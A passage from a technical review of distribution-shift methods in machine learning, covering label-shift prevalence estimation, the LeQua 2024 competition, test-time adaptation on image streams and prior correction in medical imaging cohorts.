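The raw count becomes more accurate because the classifier misses more of the remaining positives, which offsets its tendency to overestimate a rare class. The correction assumes that the classifier still finds 80% of these positives, so its estimate is too low. At the other end of the range, most positives are about books and easier to recognise, so the raw count underestimates by less and the corrected estimate is too high.

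González and colleagues conclude that correction can do harm when the class-conditional distributions change, and that there is no general way to tell which kind of shift has occurred. They consider changes in these distributions common in practice. For instance, when a group of plankton species becomes more abundant, the cause is often a single species within it.

If each review were labelled by product as well as sentiment, the experiment would be ordinary label shift with four classes, and the usual estimators would apply. This approach is not possible when the labels record only whether a review is positive or negative.

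### When the meaning of "positive" changes

To create concept shift, González and colleagues kept the reviews the same and changed the star rating at which a review counts as positive. They used equal numbers of reviews with each rating and chose the threshold separately for source and target. For example, if two or more stars count as positive in the source but only five stars do in the target, the share of positive reviews falls from 80% to 20%.

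Every estimator got worse as the two thresholds moved apart. This was unavoidable because the target text looks just like the source text, so only new labels could reveal the change. A method that works perfectly by the source's definition would estimate 80% and be wrong by 60 points. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) likewise says that estimating prevalence under concept or covariate shift often requires extra assumptions or domain knowledge.

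The experiment produced another case of biases cancelling. González and colleagues fixed the positive share at 50% in the source and 75% in the target. With the same star threshold in both, PCC underestimated the target share by about 0.15, while SLD was nearly right. They then raised the target's threshold so that three-star reviews, which were positive in the source, became negative. The classifier still classified these reviews as positive, following the source threshold, which offset part of PCC's underestimate and made PCC appear to improve. González and colleagues call such an improvement accidental and see no clever way to exploit it.

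### Why maximum likelihood tolerates small changes

SLD's errors stayed low until the change in products was nearly complete. Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, gives a theoretical reason why maximum likelihood should survive small violations of label shift. Suppose a share λ of the target cases comes from some unrelated distribution, and the aim is to estimate the class priors of the rest. With n target cases and k classes, the summed absolute error of the estimated priors satisfies

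C · (error)² ≤ λ + (k · log(n/k) + ξ) / n

with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−ξ). C is a positive constant that depends on how distinct the classes are. The last term is the ordinary uncertainty from having a limited sample. What the unrelated cases look like does not matter, only how many there are.

The result requires that no class look like a mixture of the others, because otherwise their shares would be impossible to tell apart. The classifier's probabilities must also be close to the ideal ones for the source. For the contamination to make little difference, λ must be small compared with (k/n) · log(n/k). For one of the samples of 500 reviews, with two classes, that expression is about 0.022, or 11 reviews.

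Lecestre proves a similar bound that applies when the class-conditional distributions the estimator assumes are slightly wrong. The term λ then becomes the largest squared Hellinger distance, across classes, between the assumed and true distributions. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If the assumed distributions are those of the source, the bound gives a guarantee for relaxed label shift, with the Hellinger distance as D. The guarantee is useful only when the class-conditional distributions change little. Book and electronics reviews are so easy to tell apart that their distance is probably close to 1, in which case the bound guarantees nothing.

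Even for small changes, the theory describes only how the error grows. It does not give usable error bars, because one of the constants in the proof is 2.1 million.

### LeQua 2024

LeQua is a competition for prevalence estimators. All tasks in its first edition, in 2022, used label shift. *An Overview of LeQua 2024* (Esuli, Moreo and colleagues, 2024) describes a new task, T4, in which the share of positive reviews and the mix of books and electronics both changed. The reviews came from the same Amazon collection. The source had 5,000 reviews, 90% about books, and there were 5,000 target samples of 250 reviews each.

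The official ranking used relative error, which divides the error for each class by that class's true share. An error of 2 percentage points counts as 100% for a class with a true share of 2%, but as 4% for a class with a true share of 50%. The table shows some of the entries, including the organisers' own baselines.

| Entry | Relative error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Lamarr | 0.109 | 0.0219 |
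| SLD (baseline) | 0.115 | 0.0201 |
| UniOviedo (Team 1) | 0.130 | 0.0212 |
| ACC (baseline) | 0.262 | 0.0305 |
| PACC (baseline) | 0.289 | 0.0308 |
| CC (baseline) | 1.120 | 0.0829 |
| PCC (baseline) | 1.456 | 0.1074 |

Lamarr, a team from a German research institute, won with a relative error about 5% lower than SLD's, but SLD was about 8% better on absolute error. The two methods are closely related. Lotz and Bunse (2024), in *Lamarr at LeQua2024*, describe the winning entry as maximum likelihood on the outputs of a logistic regression, with a small penalty that favours equal class shares. They found the penalty made little difference.

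SLD did about as well on T4 as on the competition's two-class label-shift task, where its relative error was 0.111 and its absolute error 0.0211. The confusion-matrix estimators had larger increases in error on T4. On the label-shift task, ACC's relative error was 0.164 and PACC's was 0.134, less than half of PACC's error on T4. The two tasks had different source sets, so the change in products may not explain all of these differences.

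These errors are far smaller than those from the complete swaps, probably for several reasons. Esuli and colleagues think that the language model they used to turn reviews into numbers, ELECTRA-Small, captured sentiment and hid much of the difference between products. The source also contained 500 electronics reviews, so no target sample consisted entirely of an unfamiliar product. The organisers also supplied 1,000 development samples with known prevalence and the same kinds of shift as the test. Lotz and Bunse used them to tune their method, and the UniOviedo team also trained on them. A hospital with a new scanner would have no such samples unless it had already diagnosed many patients scanned with it.

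T4 therefore shows that maximum likelihood can work well when both the priors and the inputs change, provided that most of the change in the inputs does not show up in the classifier's features. It does little to extend the original study to other settings, because both use two classes and Amazon reviews, and the original study, T4's baselines and its winning method all rely on logistic regression. Neither provides much evidence about problems with dozens of classes, images, or neural networks that are overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification Under Structural Covariate Shift* (2026) studies the question on data in which the cases are linked in a network.

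The workshop series behind LeQua has since expanded to include classification. Moreo and Sebastiani (2026) record in *Proceedings of the 1st International Workshop on Quantification and Classification* that the new workshop, QCDS 2026, met in Naples on 7 September 2026. Its call for papers invited new datasets and evaluation protocols but did not announce another competition.

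## Image streams: test-time adaptation when image quality and class mix change together

A classifier for images from a car or drone camera has to label each batch as it arrives, whereas a prevalence estimator for product reviews can be run once the whole sample is collected. Test-time adaptation suits image streams because it adjusts the model on each unlabelled batch and needs no source data. RLSbench resamples the target data to balance the predicted classes before applying BN-adapt or TENT, but this is hard when most of the images have not arrived yet.

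The class mix of a stream can change in two ways. Suppose a wildlife camera uses a classifier trained on equal numbers of deer and boar. If 90% of the animals at a new site are deer, the overall mix differs from the training data. If a herd of deer passes in the morning and a group of boar in the evening, the classes arrive in blocks, although the day's total may still be half and half. Papers often call both changes "label shift".

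### How the class mix moves a batch's averages

On a stream, BN-adapt and TENT rescale each feature using the average and standard deviation of the current batch. If fog raises a feature by the same amount in every image, subtracting the batch average removes the fog's effect. But the average also depends on the class mix, which is why BN-adapt wrongly flagged a third of the healthy patients in the earlier hospital example.

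In this example, the same feature now averages −1 for deer and +1 for boar, with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a cut-off at 0. Fog then adds 1 to the feature in every image, so deer average 0 and boar average 2.

- In a batch with equal numbers of each, the average is 1. BN-adapt moves the cut-off there and classifies 97.7% of the images correctly.
- In a batch with 90% deer, the average is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and accuracy falls to 69.0%, as it did in the hospital.

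The same problem occurs in reverse in a batch with 90% boar. Accuracy on a stream that alternates between the two kinds of batch is therefore 69.0%, even though the stream has equal numbers of deer and boar. The table shows this accuracy for different amounts of fog.

| Fog adds to the feature | No adaptation | BN-adapt, images shuffled | BN-adapt, images in blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 69.0% |
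| 1 | 75.0% | 97.7% | 69.0% |
| 1.5 | 57.9% | 97.7% | 69.0% |

Adaptation does the most harm when the images are clear, because they have no degradation to correct. In thick fog, it is better than no adaptation even when the images come in blocks. The figures for shuffled images leave out chance differences between batches. These differences are small, typically moving the cut-off by about 0.14 with 64 images per batch.

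The standard deviation also changes, from 1.12 in an evenly mixed batch to 0.78 in a batch with 90% deer, so BN-adapt stretches the features 43% more in the second batch. This doesn't affect predictions when there is a single feature and the cut-off is at the average, but in a deep network the later layers would receive inputs on the wrong scale.

Averaging over a longer stretch of the stream would solve the problem of blocks, because the class mix evens out, but it would not help at a site where 90% of all the animals are deer. Estimating the class priors from the whole stream and reweighting could help at that site. It would do nothing for a stream whose only problem is that it comes in blocks, since the overall priors haven't changed.

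### When the overall mix differs from the source

*Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) studies this case. It starts with a toy model of four classes, where subtracting the average restores the classifier's original performance if the classes are equally common. It then trains a classifier on a balanced version of CIFAR-10 and tests it on sets with increasingly uneven class sizes, with and without corruptions such as noise. BN-adapt's accuracy dropped substantially as the class sizes became more uneven.

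Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, tested both kinds of change in the class mix. To change the overall mix in ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with artificial corruptions, they drew class sizes from a Zipf distribution, in which a few classes are common and most are rare. Methods that adapt the network did not beat the unadapted classifier in these tests.

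Their own method, LAME, leaves the network unchanged and corrects only its predictions. It gives similar images in a batch similar labels, while keeping each prediction close to the original. If q_i(k) is the classifier's probability that image i belongs to class k, LAME repeats this update until the probabilities z settle:

z_i(k) ∝ q_i(k) · exp(Σ_j z_j(k))

The sum covers the images j whose features are closest to those of image i. Suppose the classifier gives an image a 45% chance of being a deer and a 55% chance of being a boar, and its three nearest neighbours each have a 90% chance of being deer. The update multiplies 0.45 by e^2.7 and 0.55 by e^0.3, which raises the chance of a deer to 90%. LAME never estimates the class priors. It works well when neighbouring images belong to the same class, which is more likely when a batch contains few classes.

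*Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) includes the most extreme class mix, a target with only one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The accuracies below are the unadapted scores plus the changes the paper reports. Hybrid-TTN is the paper's own method.

| | Clear images | Mildest corruption | Severest corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 70.8 | 55.6 | 14.0 |
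| TENT | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Hybrid-TTN | 48.4 | 38.5 | 10.8 |
| LAME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 31.3 |

TENT almost never recognised the one class that was present. Hybrid-TTN avoided a complete collapse but still did worse than no adaptation, even at the most severe corruption.

LAME more than doubled the accuracy on the most corrupted images, but its average of 31.3% hides large differences between classes. The spread across classes is 46.7 points, about what it would be if LAME labelled every image correctly in 31% of the classes and every image wrongly in the rest. This is consistent with how LAME works. It makes neighbouring images agree, so if most of a batch starts with the same wrong label, it is likely to give the other images that label too.

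### When classes arrive in blocks

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, built a stream that changes only the order of the classes. It has 1,000 steps, one for each ImageNet class, and each step draws 100 corrupted images. At step t, class t has probability q_max and each other class has a much smaller probability, q_min. Each class is favoured once, so the overall mix is balanced, with each class expected to supply 100 of the stream's 100,000 images.

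In the hardest version, q_min is zero and the images come strictly in class order, so a batch of 64 contains at most two classes. Niu and colleagues tested three networks on 15 corruptions at the highest severity. A ResNet-50 with batch normalisation uses averages over the batch. The other two, a ResNet-50 with group normalisation and a vision transformer (ViT-Base) with layer normalisation, average within each image, so the other images in the batch do not affect those averages.

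| Method | ResNet-50, batch norm | ResNet-50, group norm | ViT-Base, layer norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 30.6 | 29.9 |
| TENT | 2.1 | 22.0 | 47.3 |
| EATA | 0.9 | 31.6 | 49.9 |
| SAR | – | 37.2 | 58.0 |
| MEMO | 24.0 | 31.3 | 39.1 |
| DDA | 27.2 | 35.1 | 36.2 |

The batch-norm result is good evidence that blocks alone can cause a collapse. When Niu and colleagues made the classes equally likely at every step, TENT worked well on the same network with the same kind of corruption.

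For the group-norm network, however, class order is not the main reason TENT fails. TENT lowered its accuracy on 11 of the 15 corruptions, but it also did harm on heavily corrupted images when every class was equally likely at each step. Niu and colleagues found that TENT can become unstable on severely corrupted images and end up assigning everything to one class. This happens because TENT trains the network to be more confident in its predictions, whether or not they are right.

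The average gain on the transformer was large, but TENT lowered accuracy on three corruptions: frost (from 26.3 to 12.0), shot noise (from 6.7 to 1.4) and snow. On images with altered brightness, it raised accuracy from 54.7 to 76.1.

Niu and colleagues designed SAR to prevent such collapses. It ignores images with very uncertain predictions, looks for parameters that can change slightly without much effect, and resets the model when predictions become suspiciously confident. SAR was more accurate than no adaptation for all 15 corruptions on the transformer, but less accurate for four on the group-norm network, including snow, where accuracy fell from 40.4% to 23.9%.

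MEMO and DDA improved the average accuracy of all three networks. MEMO adapts the model to altered copies of a single image, then resets the model. DDA does not change the classifier, but uses an image generator to make the image look more like the source data. Neither method carries information from one image to the next, so the order of the classes cannot affect them. Both are much slower than TENT, which took 110 seconds to process 50,000 images. On the same processor, MEMO took about 16 hours and DDA about 41 hours.

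*Adapt in the Wild* (2025) repeats the comparison on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of objects. This shift is closer to the style changes in Office-Home and DomainNet than to noise or fog. TENT lowered the batch-norm network's accuracy from 36.2% to 6.6% but raised the transformer's from 43.1% to 45.2%. SAR², an extension of SAR, raised the transformer's accuracy to 56.2%.

LAME also did well on ordered streams. Boudiaf and colleagues tested it on three, one made from ImageNet-V2 and two from videos, and it gained an average of 6.7 points over no adaptation. The two video streams contain only 30 and 76 classes, compared with the 1,000 the classifier had learned, so their overall class mix also differs from the source. ImageNet-V2 has the same number of images in every class, so it is a cleaner test of class order, and LAME gained 15 points on it.

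### Settings and larger models

A learning rate or other setting that works well for TENT on one stream can fail badly on another. Boudiaf and colleagues tuned TENT separately on each of 12 validation streams and applied each set of settings to the other streams. In the worst case, accuracy was 66 points lower than without adaptation.

The user may not notice the failure. In one experiment on images in class order, TENT's predictions became steadily more confident at all three learning rates, but the model was collapsing at two of them, and only labels could have revealed the collapse.

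For their main comparison, Boudiaf and colleagues used a single ResNet-50 to find the settings for each method that worked best on average over the validation streams, then applied those settings to other networks. The table gives average accuracy over seven test streams: two with no added change in class mix, two with Zipf class sizes and the three ordered ones.

| Network | No adaptation | TENT | SHOT-IM | PseudoLabel | LAME |
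|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 47.3 | 28.6 | 43.0 | 33.1 | 51.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 52.1 | 49.7 | 52.1 | 52.2 | 55.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 54.9 | 53.0 | 55.0 | 55.2 | 58.8 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 62.7 | 53.3 | 59.6 | 59.6 | 66.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 67.7 | 54.0 | 65.3 | 69.9 | 71.2 |

SHOT-IM trains the network to make predictions that are individually confident but varied overall. It did worse than no adaptation on three of the five networks. PseudoLabel did worse than no adaptation on two, and TENT did worse on all five. Boudiaf and colleagues tested BN-adapt on three versions of ResNet-50, and it did worse than no adaptation on all three.

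Larger networks were more accurate before adaptation, but they were not reliably safer to adapt. TENT lowered accuracy by almost 19 points on ResNet-18 and only 2 on ResNet-101, but by nearly 14 on ViT-B/16, even though that network had been pretrained on a much larger set of images. The training procedure mattered at least as much as size. On another ResNet-50, trained differently, TENT lowered accuracy from 53.4 to 28.5.

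With TENT, the transformer lost accuracy here but gained 17 points in the tests by Niu and colleagues, which used different settings and only severely corrupted images. Those images left TENT much more room to improve accuracy. A transformer avoids the problem of batch averages, but TENT can still reinforce its errors by making it more confident in wrong predictions.

*On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) introduces TTAB, a benchmark of ten adaptation methods, because earlier studies used inconsistent settings. TTAB has separate experiments for streams with correlated classes and for targets whose class mix differs from the training data, and it combines each with corruption. Its comparisons use test labels to choose each method's settings, so they measure what a method could achieve with ideal tuning, which someone with an unlabelled stream could not count on.

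### CLIP with few classes in a batch

CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, can classify images without labelled training data for the task. It compares an image with a short text description of each class and picks the best match. A user can therefore list hundreds of classes when only a few are present, such as when sorting satellite images of one small area.

In *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, Zanella, Fuchs and colleagues (2025) tested methods that adjust CLIP's predictions for an image using the other images in its batch. They used 11 datasets, including photographs, satellite images and textures, and varied how many classes appeared in each batch. Each batch was a separate task, so this changed the overall class mix. CLIP without adaptation averaged 65.2.

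| Classes present | Images in batch | Dirichlet | ZLaP | TransCLIP | StatA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 64 | 68.5 | 27.5 | 38.9 | 70.4 |
| 5–25 | 64 | 67.5 | 44.7 | 42.7 | 67.4 |
| 5–25 | 1,000 | 64.4 | 41.5 | 56.5 | 69.7 |
| 50–100 | 1,000 | 33.6 | 58.4 | 64.4 | 69.0 |
| All | whole dataset | 29.5 | 66.4 | 70.3 | 69.9 |

Dirichlet penalises the use of many classes, so it did well when few were present and badly otherwise. TransCLIP clusters images, which tends to favour clusters of equal size. It was the best method on whole datasets but lost 26 points when a batch had one to four classes. Each method would look like a clear improvement over CLIP in a benchmark that tested only the class mix that suits it.

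StatA, which Zanella and colleagues propose, also groups images into clusters, but it limits how far each cluster can move from the text description of its class. The new centre is a weighted average:

centre = β · (average of the images) + (1 − β) · (text description), where β = n / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of images the method currently assigns to the class. With no images, the centre stays at the text description. With one, it moves halfway to the image, and with nine, it moves 90% of the way. An absent class therefore does not drift towards images from other classes. StatA beat CLIP on average in every test, but not on every dataset. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, it scored 45.0 against CLIP's 48.3 with small batches of 5 to 25 classes.

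Zanella and colleagues also ran whole datasets as streams and varied how strongly the classes clustered in time without changing the overall class mix. The average effects were much smaller. TENT scored 65.8 with weak clustering and 64.5 when the classes came one after another. TDA, which stores examples of each class as it runs, fell from 67.7 to 66.6 and stayed above CLIP.

TENT lowers accuracy only slightly on average, but it can lower it much more on EuroSAT. It raised CLIP's accuracy on that dataset from 48.3 to 51.8 with weak clustering, but lowered it to 37.0 when the classes arrived separately. CLIP's image encoder has no batch-normalisation layers, so biased batch averages cannot explain the drop.

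These results show that large-scale pretraining does not make adaptation safe. All the tests used CLIP with ViT-B/16, so they don't show whether adaptation would harm a larger CLIP less. They also didn't measure how far the images of each class differ from those in CLIP's training data.

### Correcting the class mix of zero-shot models and streams

CLIP is also biased toward some classes because they were more common in its training data. Ordinary reweighting divides the target priors by the source priors, but people other than the developer may not know the source priors. *OTTER* (Shin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) avoids this division by taking an estimate of the target mix and finding the most plausible set of labels with exactly that mix.

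In an example with two images and two classes, CLIP's probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6 for the first image and 0.1 and 0.9 for the second, so it puts both in class 2. If the user specifies one image per class, there are two possible assignments. Putting the first image in class 1 and the second in class 2 has a combined score of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, while the reverse has 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so OTTER chooses the first assignment.

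Shin and colleagues prove that this gives the best possible predictions if the specified mix is right, the model is calibrated on its source data and the class-conditional distributions stay fixed. The last condition limits the result to ordinary label shift. They also show that the error can grow with mistakes in either the mix or the probabilities. They report average accuracy gains of 4.8% on 17 image datasets and 15.9% on 4 text datasets, but the main tests supplied the exact class mix, which a user would normally have to estimate.

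A correct overall class mix can still cause errors in an ordered stream. If both images in the example belonged to class 2, because the stream had reached a block of that class, OTTER would force one of them into the wrong class. To avoid this, the user would need to know the class mix of the current batch or wait for the whole stream.

ROID estimates the mix from each batch. *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023), a survey, explains that it averages the predicted probabilities in the batch and then smooths the result:

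smoothed prior = (batch average + γ) / (1 + γK)

K is the number of classes, and a larger γ brings the priors closer together. Suppose one of ten classes has an average of 0.80 and the other nine have 0.022 each. With γ = 0.1, the smoothed priors are 0.45 and 0.061, so the common class is about 7 times as likely as each of the others, down from 36. ROID smooths more when the batch looks evenly mixed, to avoid favouring a class by accident.

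The batch average doesn't account for the classifier's errors, so a correction based on it can amplify them, as in the earlier example of kettles and mugs. Smoothing limits the damage but doesn't help distinguish a group of boar from a herd of deer that look like boar in the fog.

*Label Shift Adapter for Test-Time Adaptation under Covariate and Label Shifts* trains a small network on source data before deployment to turn a class mix into parameters for part of the classifier. The adapter can work alongside TENT as the stream comes in, but it needs the class mix as an input. Corrales and Ríos Insua (2026), in *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation*, treat prior tuning and the gradual change of a model's parameters as parts of one statistical model, and frame the underlying problem as covariate shift over time.

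## Hospitals, scanners and patient cohorts

Hospitals naturally differ in both their patients and their images, whereas researchers created the shifts in the image streams by adding fog and noise and choosing the order of the classes. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports that 36 of 78 test cases at Duke University were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory University and 447 of 449 in a third dataset, iCAD. Emory's patients were also younger than Duke's, and iCAD's were older. All the models in the study performed worse when moved between institutions.

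A natural change like this is the most realistic test of a prior estimator, but researchers can't vary one part of it while holding the rest fixed. Many therefore keep the real difference between sites or scanners and set the prevalence themselves by resampling patients.

### Breast-cancer subtypes in three cohorts

Liu, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping*, tested an estimator of class priors on a naturally occurring shift. They trained a logistic regression on 958 patients from METABRIC, a breast-cancer cohort, to predict a tumour's molecular subtype from its gene activity. They applied it to two other cohorts, TCGA-BRCA (987 patients) and GSE21653 (266 patients), where gene activity had been measured with different technology. The class mix also differed, with Luminal A, the most common subtype, making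 up 36% of the METABRIC training set and 51% of TCGA-BRCA.

The cohorts also use different lists of subtypes. METABRIC has six, including "claudin-low", which makes up 9.5% of its training set. The other two cohorts follow the PAM50 standard, which has five subtypes and no claudin-low category, so any claudin-low prediction there is an error. The classifier made 75 such predictions in TCGA-BRCA.

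Liu and colleagues estimated the class priors with the maximum-likelihood loop, stopping when the estimate changed by less than one millionth. They ran it once with all six subtypes and once with claudin-low fixed at zero. They also tried removing claudin-low and rescaling the other probabilities, without estimating any priors. They based the decision to remove it on the published definition of PAM50, not on the target labels.

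| | TCGA-BRCA accuracy | TCGA-BRCA macro F1 | GSE21653 accuracy | GSE21653 macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 73.76 | 0.585 | 63.16 | 0.504 |
| Claudin-low removed | 79.74 | 0.757 | 68.42 | 0.626 |
| Claudin-low removed, priors estimated | 80.65 | 0.737 | 74.06 | 0.683 |
| Priors estimated over all six subtypes | 75.99 | 0.586 | 68.42 | 0.541 |

Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each class and then averages over the classes, so rare subtypes count as much as common ones. Part of its rise in TCGA-BRCA comes from the scoring, because the uncorrected 0.585 includes a zero for claudin-low. Without that class, the same predictions average 0.702 over the five PAM50 subtypes.

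Removing claudin-low gave most of the gain in accuracy on TCGA-BRCA. Estimating the priors added less than a point there and lowered macro F1, because it favoured the common subtypes. On GSE21653, which has many more basal-like tumours than METABRIC, estimating the priors added 5.6 points and raised macro F1. A classifier trained only on the other five subtypes did about as well as the corrected one on TCGA-BRCA (80.04%) but worse on GSE21653 (69.55%).

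When the loop ran over all six subtypes, it gave claudin-low a prior of 7.5% in TCGA-BRCA and 7.2% in GSE21653, where the recorded share is zero. The TCGA-BRCA figure barely differs from the raw count of 7.6%, so the loop corrected almost nothing there.

Liu and colleagues explain that the loop has no signal to push the share to zero. Their simulations suggest more narrowly that the estimator fails at this task mainly when its assumption that the inputs of each class stay the same is violated. When that assumption held and the priors of the remaining classes did not shift, a rule based on the loop's estimates identified the missing classes with an F1 of 0.995. With the largest change in inputs and a shift in the priors, its F1 fell to 0.543.

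The 7.5% figure may be correct by METABRIC's definitions. Claudin-low was not an option when TCGA-BRCA was labelled, so tumours that METABRIC would have called claudin-low probably have other labels there. In a subset of 694 patients, 31 of the 64 tumours that the classifier called claudin-low were recorded as basal-like. A tumour's gene activity does not depend on its label, so unlabelled data cannot show which naming convention a cohort follows. González and colleagues met the same limit when they changed the star rating that counted as positive.

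Liu and colleagues tried other ways to detect a missing class. One fits the target data under every plausible list of subtypes and picks the one that fits best after a penalty for complexity. It falsely detected a missing class in 27 of 30 simulated cohorts with none missing. In a larger simulation of 720 cohorts, the simple rule based on the maximum-likelihood estimate had the highest F1 of six detectors, but it found the exact set of missing classes only 55% of the time. A version with a statistically calibrated threshold raised false alarms from 17 to 73 among the 120 cohorts with no missing classes.

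They conclude that the list of classes has to come from the cohort's documentation. In their simulations, ignoring the absence of Claudin-low lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points, compared with 11.3 for Luminal A. Recording Luminal B tumours as Luminal A reduced accuracy by 12.0 points, yet it still looked respectable at 79.4%.

Liu and colleagues may have made the priors harder to estimate when they replaced each gene's measurements with ranks within the cohort to remove differences between technologies. Ranking gives every gene the same overall distribution in both cohorts, but a gene that is active mainly in Luminal A tumours should be more active in a cohort with more of these tumours. BN-adapt has the same problem because it recentres features on the target average.

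### White blood cells from four imaging systems

Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, measured the harm from this kind of recentring and from BBSE. For each of 15 pretrained image networks, they trained a simple classifier on white blood cells from one imaging system, then applied it to three other public collections, one including smartphone pictures taken through a microscope. The differences in equipment are real, but they created the class mixes by resampling each collection in six ways, some of which resemble real blood, where neutrophils dominate.

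BBSE lowered macro F1 in all 18 combinations of collection and mix, by 0.035 on average. This is probably because the classifiers scored between 0.98 and 0.997 on their home data, so the source confusion matrix contained hardly any errors and BBSE barely corrected the raw count. On the new equipment, scores fell by 34% to 72%. Classifiers built on two of the networks recognised only 16% to 20% of lymphocytes and mistook the others for neutrophils. If 30% of the cells are lymphocytes, such a classifier mistakes about 25 lymphocytes for neutrophils in every 100 cells. Reweighting with that count then makes it even more likely to call a cell a neutrophil.

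Macro F1 also puts prior correction at a disadvantage, as per-class accuracy did in Tan, Peng and Saenko's benchmark. But maximum likelihood would have been unreliable here too, because it needs calibrated probabilities, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.4 percentage points on the original data to 35 on data from the new equipment.

Recentring and rescaling the features on the target's statistics helped when the classes were balanced or mildly uneven. But it lowered macro F1 by 0.07 with a realistic blood mix, and by 0.08 with an even larger share of neutrophils. Sharma and Tapadiva's alternative, class-balanced re-standardisation, first labels the cells with the source classifier and averages the features within each predicted class. It then centres the features on the unweighted mean of these class averages, so each predicted class counts equally however many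 cells it contains.

This raised the mean score in all 18 combinations, by 0.059 on average. Individual networks still lost accuracy in 29 of 270 cases, by up to 0.09, and the method achieved only 61% of the gain that true labels would have allowed. Adding BBSE changed almost nothing. RLSbench similarly found that balancing the predicted classes made BN-adapt, a feature correction, safer on Camelyon.

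### Mammography scanners with nearly equal prevalence

The 2023 score-mapping method by Roschewitz and colleagues relies on prevalence staying roughly the same. They tested it on breast-screening data from Britain and Hungary, where prevalence differed naturally but only slightly. The last two columns give sensitivity plus specificity minus 1.

| Scanner | Country | Cases | Positive images | Before mapping | After mapping |
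|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hologic (reference) | UK | 3,221 | 2.5% | – | – |
| IMS Giotto | Hungary | 4,152 | 1.8% | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens | UK | 3,904 | 1.9% | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE Healthcare | UK | 4,115 | 1.8% | 0.644 | 0.640 |

The method is meant to restore the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity, and it largely did so on all three new scanners. On the Siemens and GE machines, it raised one and lowered the other by almost the same amount. About 250 cases from a new scanner were enough. The mapping never changes the order in which the classifier ranks patients, so it cannot help if the new images make ill and healthy patients harder to tell apart.

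Screening fits the method's assumption because a fall in prevalence from, say, 2.5% to 1.8% changes the class proportions by only 0.7 percentage points and barely affects the distribution of scores.

For larger differences, Roschewitz and colleagues propose resampling the reference data to the new site's prevalence before mapping. The hospital must then know that prevalence or collect some diagnoses to estimate it, since it cannot rely on a label-shift estimate from a new scanner's data.

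### Identifying which change has occurred

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, try to find out from unlabelled images whether prevalence, image characteristics or both have changed. Their procedure uses the diagnostic classifier and a second network, trained without diagnoses, that turns images into features:

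1. Compare the classifier's outputs and the second network's features between reference and new images. If neither differs significantly, report no shift.
2. Estimate the new prevalence and resample the reference set to match it.
3. Compare the features again. If they no longer differ, attribute the shift to prevalence alone.
4. If they still differ, the images have changed. If the outputs differed before the resampling but not after it, prevalence has changed as well.

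On EMBED, an American mammography collection, comparing outputs alone detected 25% of scanner changes with 250 exams, while most feature comparisons detected at least 80%. Comparing outputs was better at detecting changes in prevalence.

The researchers created every shift by choosing which patients to include, so the prevalence changes are resampled. The images themselves come from different real scanners, sites or patient groups. With 1,000 test images, the procedure recognised combined changes at these rates:

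| Dataset | What changed along with prevalence | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| RSNA Pneumonia (chest X-rays) | share of women | 97% |
| PadChest (chest X-rays) | share of women | 75% |
| PadChest | scanner | 77% |
| EMBED (mammograms) | scanner | 79% |
| RETINA (photographs of the retina) | site | 100% |

It recognised a change in prevalence alone 95% of the time with 1,000 images, and a change of scanner or site alone 89% of the time with about 500.

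Step 2 is the weak point, because the prevalence estimator (CPMCN) assumes ordinary label shift. Suppose that in the hospital example prevalence now stays at 30%, but the new scanner lowers sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.70 and raises specificity from 0.90 to 0.95. The share of positive results falls from 34% to 24.5%, and the standard correction gives an estimated prevalence of 18.1%. A reference set resampled to 18.1% also gives 24.5% positive results, so the outputs match again while the features still differ. The procedure would report that prevalence and images had both changed, although only the images had.

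In practice the procedure compares whole distributions of scores, which can expose a mismatch that a count of positives hides. Its 89% success rate on changes of scanner or site suggests that it usually detects such mismatches. But these rates measure only how often it identifies the right type of shift, not how accurate the estimated prevalence is. A correct result of "both" is a reason to distrust that estimate.

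### Thirty tasks in which only prevalence changed

Prior correction looks much better in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023). Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues collected 30 medical classification tasks with 1,200 to 121,583 images each, including X-rays, endoscopy, MRI and microscopy. For every task they set aside 30% of the data as the deployment population and subsampled it so that the largest class was up to ten times the size of the smallest, which is a 91% to 9% split when there are two classes. The scanners, sites and patients came from the same dataset throughout, so this is ordinary label shift by construction.

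The correction recalibrates the trained classifier on held-out source data, weighting each class by the ratio of its target prior to its source prior. It fits one temperature for all classes and one offset per class. The offsets are necessary because a temperature can make predictions more or less confident but cannot shift them toward a particular class.

With this correction, the calibration error stayed close to zero over the whole range of prevalences, and the average cost of wrong decisions fell by 25%. The benefit remained when Godau and colleagues added small random errors to the prevalences. Of 53 papers that used the same datasets, only one explicitly mentioned recalibration.

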